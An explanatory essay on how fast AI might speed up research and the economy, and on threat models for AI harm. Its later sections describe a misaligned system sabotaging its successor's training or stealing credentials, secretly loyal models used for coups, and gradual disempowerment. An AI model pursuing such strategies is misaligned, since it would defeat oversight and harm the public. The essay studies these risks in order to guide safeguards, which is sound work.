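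A test based on one invention can't establish much, but it fits METR's findings if AI has mainly sped up coding and experiments that people choose. That would also help explain why observers disagree about whether AI is ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks instead at how long a task AI can complete on its own, with 80 percent success, in real work at OpenAI and Google, and finds that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long.

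### Where computing power binds

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. Training compute didn't grow any faster, so doubling the pace would have required algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

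Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold to increase progress two- to threefold. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra estimates that labour has grown roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. On these assumptions, computing power is already a serious constraint, because a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled progress.

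Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme view of this constraint, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.

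The speed of takeoff depends largely on whether ideas that work in small experiments also work in huge models. Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell whether they do.

Slow grid connections could therefore hold back research as well as sales, because they limit how many chips a company can run. The effect would be gradual, though, because a company short of computing power can move chips from serving customers to research without anyone's permission.

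### When would the feedback loop run away?

Economists usually model this loop with an equation for how quickly ideas improve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the version that recent work on AI uses:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as old ones accumulate.

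Once AI does all the research, the labour available is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, or L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the percentage rate at which software improves keeps rising, even if the company never buys another chip. If λ is smaller, the rate declines. Researchers often express this as the ratio r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

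Chan and colleagues report estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They caution that the data are limited, and the estimates come from a period when human research teams grew gradually. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, but these couldn't all work at once on steps that must be done in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could postpone an explosion.

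Software also doesn't have to sustain the acceleration alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model a network of sectors in which automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Whether growth explodes depends on the two loops together.

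As a simplified example, suppose AI does all the research on software and chip design, and r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. With only one of them improving, progress would slow down. But better software and better chips each add to the research labour available for both, so the two values add up to 1.2 and progress accelerates.

Institutions matter much more in that example than in a purely software explosion. Better chips are useful only after someone manufactures and installs them, and higher output can't fund research until businesses are allowed to use the AI. If r for software alone is below 1, slow permits could prevent an explosion, but if it is above 1, an explosion inside the laboratory doesn't depend on the rest of the economy.

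Ord adds a limit that does not depend on r, which he calls the generation time. This is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. If every generation takes three months and doubles the software's efficiency, efficiency rises 16-fold a year, which is very fast but still steady exponential growth. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

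Long training runs currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though companies can improve a finished model repeatedly without retraining it. A regulator could set a minimum time between model generations by requiring tests before a company uses a new model internally. If a generation took one week, adding a four-week test would cut the number of generations from 52 a year to about ten. This requirement would slow a laboratory more directly than most institutional limits, but it would have to be newly introduced.

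### Factories that build factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the feedback from AI into three loops: better software, better chip technology, and the production of more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives software about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, chip technology about 65 percent, and chip production about 80 percent. Chip production seems the most likely to do so because a second factory can double output without any new ideas, but it is the slowest loop and needs the most permits.

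In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar extended this argument to physical production. In their account, AI would first direct human workers through phones or headsets, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that, with today's physical technology and AI that could do all the thinking, robots and their factories could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

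These are estimates of what machines could do if people let them, but delays greatly slow anything that grows by copying itself. A stock of robots that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. If permits for each new factory take an extra year, the stock doubles every two years and grows only 32-fold in that time. The owners could avoid most of this delay by applying for the next permit while they build the current factory, or by getting one permit for a very large site.

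In the *AI 2027* scenario, governments grant permission in advance. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, where AI can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. OpenBrain buys car factories and converts them to make robots. By early 2030, the robots have filled the zones and spread into the ocean.

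In the scenario, software accelerates first and industry follows when the state clears the way, which fits the argument about permits. The scenario also assumes that both governments act within months, because each fears the other and superintelligent AI advises their officials. A real special economic zone can grow very fast. Shenzhen's economy grew by more than 20 percent a year on average for over two decades after China made the city such a zone in 1980. But Shenzhen started small and drew workers, machines and money from elsewhere, which a whole country can't do to the same extent.

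American chip factories are a less encouraging precedent for such speed. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, despite billions of dollars in federal support. Congress exempted many subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review in 2024, when several were already under construction. Strong state backing removed an institutional barrier, but only after years of debate, and companies still needed time to build factories and train staff.

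The Texas permit freeze also shows that rivalry with China doesn't guarantee local consent. A government could override local opposition in an emergency, and much of *AI 2027* depends on officials believing they are in one. If the software acceleration happens quietly, they may not believe it until late.

### What forecasters expect for the whole economy

Most economists who have published forecasts expect modest growth. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6 percent of US output over ten years and cut their costs by an average of 14.4 percent. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent for the whole decade, far below even Cowen's half a percentage point a year. The result depends on the share of tasks AI can profitably do, which Acemoglu based on studies of much weaker models.

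People who model full automation get very different answers from Acemoglu's. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 report in which Davidson tentatively gave a 30 percent chance of growth above 30 percent a year this century, if sufficiently advanced AI exists. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu asked what existing kinds of AI would do within ten years, while Davidson asked what might happen after AI could replace most human labour.

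Forecasts of when AI could do so vary just as widely. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simple model in which AI does 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Many people now expect it sooner because of the speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

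Researchers in the field gave much later dates in a large 2023 survey. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute part of the 69-year gap to the time needed to deploy the machines across the economy, which would make the gap striking evidence that institutions are slow.

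That reading is doubtful, because the survey asked when machines could do each job better and more cheaply, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The gap mainly suggests that respondents answered nearly the same question differently when it was about jobs instead of tasks. It provides little evidence of how long permits and licences will delay AI.

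### Would growth statistics give a warning?

One might expect economic growth to speed up before AI transforms the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year.

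Christiano argues that powerful AI will have slightly weaker predecessors. Before an AI can speed up progress tenfold, there will be one that can speed it up threefold. That system would already be extremely valuable, so many companies would compete to build and use it. Its effects would therefore appear in the economy while people still had time to respond.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, disagreed with him in a 2021 exchange. Yudkowsky argued that regulation could keep AI out of much of the economy even after it became very capable. If AI systems aren't legally allowed to build houses or practise medicine, their ability to do so adds nothing to economic output. Meanwhile, AI research could continue, and growth could look normal until shortly before the systems became powerful enough to transform the world without anyone's permission.

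The way statisticians measure output strengthens Yudkowsky's argument. National accounts generally value the software and research that a company produces for its own use at what they cost to make. So if a laboratory doubles the pace of its research on the same budget, measured output doesn't change. Even fast-growing sales can be hard to notice in the national total. If AI companies' combined sales in the United States rose from $100 billion to $200 billion in a year, that would add at most a third of a percent to an economy of about $30 trillion.

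So far, the events of 2026 fit Yudkowsky's order better than Christiano's. METR's evidence suggests that AI research has sped up greatly, while US output per hour has grown at an ordinary rate. But Christiano was right that valuable AI would attract huge investment before it reached its full power. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Christiano's prediction about output hasn't failed either, since world output hasn't come close to doubling in a year.

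Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how reassuring ordinary economic statistics should be. Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeoff within three years at 20 percent, and then the economy has another ordinary year. Assume that 95 percent of years are ordinary when no takeoff is near. Christiano thinks an ordinary year would be unusual just before a takeoff. If the chance of an ordinary year just before a takeoff is 20 percent, the estimated chance of a takeoff should drop to 5 percent. Yudkowsky thinks an ordinary year is quite likely even then. If the chance of an ordinary year is 80 percent, the estimate should drop only to about 17 percent.

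## What does it imply for how AI could cause serious harm?

AI could do serious damage while the growth statistics still look ordinary. A gang that uses AI to attack a hospital's computers doesn't need a licence, a planning permit or FDA approval, so the barriers that hold back AI's benefits may hardly slow the harm. The main threat models (step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause serious harm) differ greatly in how many people have to cooperate before the harm happens.

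| Threat | Whose cooperation it needs | Barriers that could slow it | Barriers that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or hostile states | Hardly anyone's, beyond suppliers of models and materials | AI companies' checks on users; screening of DNA orders; policing | Product approval, professional licences, planning rules |
| Loss of control of a misaligned system | At first, only its developer's | Limits on what the system can access; monitoring; tests before internal use | Rules that apply only when a company releases a model |
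| Seizure of power by a small group | Soldiers, police and officials, unless AI replaces them | Courts, legislatures, divided military command | Rules that the group itself enforces |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Firms, voters and governments, one decision at a time | Licences, human sign-off, elections | Criminal law and computer security, since nobody attacks anything |

Misuse has already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. A developer can't do that when attackers run a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

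A misaligned system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If its plans required factories or power stations, it would need land and permits, and identity checks at banks and cloud companies might slow it too. But it could do lasting damage earlier, while still at the company that built it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Few outside rules apply inside the company, which is also why AI research can speed up freely.

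### Breaking one link

Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also speed up its harms, because someone who wants to cause great damage may need to break only one of them. He gives the example of a bad actor using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The earlier example of design and assembly shows how much easier it is to cut output than to raise it. With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times as much design only doubled output. If an attack instead cuts design to a thousandth of its normal level, output falls by 99.8 percent.

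According to Princeton's summary (2026) of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, weak links might delay explosive growth by 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality, political problems and AI's existential risks. This argument is reasonable for dangers that come with explosive growth. But an attack that needs to break only one link could come while the economy is still growing by 2 percent a year.

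Jones's argument is weaker when people can quickly repair the damage. In May 2021 criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the US East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline for about six days and many petrol stations ran dry, but deliveries resumed.

Some attacks are also chains with weak links. A biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to spread anthrax killed nobody. An AI that helps with one step adds little if the attacker still fails at another. The imbalance Jones describes should therefore be greatest where an attack takes few steps and the repair takes many.

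### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software nearly fits that description. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks.

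Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. By May 22, the work had piled up at every stage that needed a person.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
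| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Many of the 530 were recent, and serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, so more fixes were still to come. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Companies repaired their own code much faster. Business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Much of the difference is organisational, because a company can tell its programmers to drop other work, but nobody can order a volunteer to do so.

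Almost five months after the project began, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the total at 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of them as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. The higher number is less than 2 percent of the total.

These totals probably overstate the danger. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. The security expert Bruce Schneier also distrusts the figures because Anthropic has released so little detail (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). False alarms still take up maintainers' time.

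An unpatched flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, but Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models soon. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products, so they have an interest in sounding urgent.

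Even a finished patch protects nobody until users install it. The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 English hospital trusts and other health service bodies in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix. But organisations have good reason to test updates before installing them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

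### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, can take far longer to repair because many systems have to change together. The signature scheme HAWK was an easy case because nobody was using it yet. It was a candidate for a new US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, in about 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result.

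Checking such discoveries can already take longer than making them. The same model spent a week on an improved attack against a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the flaws weaken the affected standards or break them completely. Outsiders therefore can't judge how quickly the standards need to be replaced.

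Replacements already exist. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, and the two companies say the newly found weaknesses don't affect these standards. But full adoption of a new cryptographic standard has historically taken 10 to 20 years, according to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). Programmers have to revise communication protocols and software libraries, and manufacturers have to upgrade security hardware. Organisations then have to buy the new products and fit them into old systems. A hospital, for example, often can't switch its software until everything that software depends on has switched.

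Federal agencies have to move key exchange in their most sensitive systems to the new post-quantum standards by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031 (Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster, and advised them to decide what to do about equipment they can't update (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

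Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. An alarmed organisation with money and control over its own systems can evidently move much faster than the historical average. A small water company with twenty-year-old equipment has neither advantage. Faster migration can't protect messages that spies have already copied and stored in the hope of decrypting them later.

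The new standards may not last either. In separate papers a few days earlier, Anthropic had reported results that weaken the mathematical case for two of them, but no practical way to break either. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards. In a July comment quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is already replacing its cryptography and can still choose the replacements.

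### Can limits outside the model contain the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor find slow institutions more reassuring. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it. Many decisions come between a more capable model and its effects on society, and people can intervene at each one. Many of the limits on an AI system also lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a bank requires two employees to approve every large transfer, a more capable payment program still has to wait for both.

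Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control AI even if its goals are flawed, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their original essay recommended familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring and giving a system only the access it needs. Liability would give companies a reason to use them. They prefer to counter misuse by protecting the target. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the user is selling shoes or committing fraud, but an email provider can scan incoming messages.

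Computer security supports part of this. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helps protect an organisation even if it hasn't installed the latest patch. Delay can also leave time to prepare, as it has for the move to new cryptography.

But criminals don't submit to audits or wait for a sign-off, so every possible target needs limits around it, including small organisations that can't afford them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The slow spread of electric motors is therefore not evidence that AI will be easy to control.

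Human sign-off could also lose its value as AI improves. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, gives chess as an example. The former champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chess is exceptional because speed matters so much, and that in many other fields trained people with good tools are already close to the best possible performance. The reply's counterexample is predicting a protein's shape, where accuracy had stalled at about 40 percent until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

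An official who can't follow an AI's reasoning can still refuse to sign, but she has no good basis for deciding when. She is likely to approve nearly everything, especially if refusing makes her office look slow. Limits on access should stay effective for longer than human approval, because they work even if nobody understands the system. A program without the password to a bank's payment system can't transfer money unless it can steal the password or persuade someone to hand it over.

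The two sides also disagree about what further research could settle. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth, which is uncertain only until astronomers measure the asteroid's path more precisely. *AI is Not Normal Technology* considers it closer to the risk of nuclear war, which depends on what people do. If that is right, waiting for better measurements won't be enough, and governments have to choose safeguards while they are still uncertain.

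### Rulers who need other people

One of the oldest protections against tyranny is that tyrants need other people to cooperate. In March 1920 soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of a new German government. Workers across the country went on strike, many civil servants refused to follow his orders, and he gave up after four days.

Refusing orders doesn't always work, because a ruler can survive refusals unless they are widespread. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and other units opened fire.

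*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end this dependence by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A head of state could give military and police work to AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and the model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build. A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping far more capable AI for itself.

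A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each participant has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people would almost certainly leak, but one that needs 20 people and a large number of AI systems would have an 82 percent chance of staying secret. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but real soldiers and officials watch what their colleagues do.

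Slow military purchasing and a divided command would make it harder for a leader to replace soldiers with obedient machines. They would do little against an AI system with a secret loyalty, because officials would approve it in good faith. Detecting the loyalty would require independent experts with deep access to the model and its training. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such audits, along with training AI to refuse to help with coups and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

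An AI that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a democracy better than frightened soldiers do. But the protection would last only until someone with the power to retrain the AI chose to make it obey.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose the same protection without anyone seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, strikes no longer threaten anyone. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has more reason to please them and less to please voters. The companies can then use their influence to loosen the rules that still require people to do some of the work.

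Each step in handing work and decisions to AI may be legal and look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that keeps slow human managers loses customers to one that replaces them, and a ministry that won't use AI advice makes worse decisions than one that does. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that people would find the process very hard to reverse once they had lost the economic power that made others listen to them.

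This process consists of the ordinary adoption of AI, so almost every institutional barrier slows it. For example, a licensing law that keeps human doctors in charge of prescriptions leaves doctors with some power to strike. But the process also weakens the barriers, because as people lose influence, they become less able to defend them.

Pensioners do little work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. This is a good counterexample to the idea that influence depends on work. However, pensioners have children who work, and today's workers expect to retire, so many people with economic power have reasons to protect pensions. If hardly anyone worked, that support would be much weaker.

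Countries that depend on oil revenue give mixed evidence. Saudi Arabia's rulers don't tax their citizens' wages and hold no national elections. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, but it had strong courts, parties and unions before the oil money arrived. Norway's example suggests people should secure their rights and their share of AI's income while their work still gives them bargaining power.

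### Which barriers are worth their cost?

A safeguard that costs the United States $3 billion a year, about 0.01 percent of its output, pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that would destroy a whole year's output by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so it makes more sense to judge a safeguard by whether the harm would have to get past it and how much ordinary activity it would also stop.

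Screening orders for synthetic DNA is inexpensive, delays few legitimate customers and obstructs anyone who needs to buy the material for a weapon. Limits on what an AI system can access inside its developer's own network are more disruptive because they slow research. They are still among the best candidate safeguards, since a misaligned system would meet few other barriers there.

Medicare's refusal to pay for mammograms that AI reads alone is a poor safeguard against serious harm. It may prevent some misdiagnoses, which trials can measure, but it has almost no effect on hackers, coups or a system that escapes control. It bears on these larger threats only by keeping radiologists employed, and there are cheaper ways to preserve people's influence than paying them for work a machine does better.

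A moratorium on data centres is harder to judge. If it covered enough of the world, it would give people more time to prepare for all these threats. A local one would mostly move the computers elsewhere. Either kind would limit the computing power available for repairing software as well as for attacking it.

Rules that delay repairs should be removed first. If a hospital needs eighteen months of purchasing approvals to replace vulnerable equipment, attackers can exploit that equipment in the meantime. A few days of testing before installing a patch are worth keeping because they can prevent failures like CrowdStrike's, but a long wait for signatures adds little safety.

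Human control over the use of force is worth keeping even if machines would do the job faster. Armies, courts and police forces exist to protect people's rights as well as to save money, and making them somewhat less efficient costs the economy little. Human control protects people only if those carrying out an order understand it, can refuse it and are too numerous for a leader to replace them all. Military rivalry threatens human control more than the economic cost does, because a country whose weapons need a person's approval could lose to one whose weapons don't.
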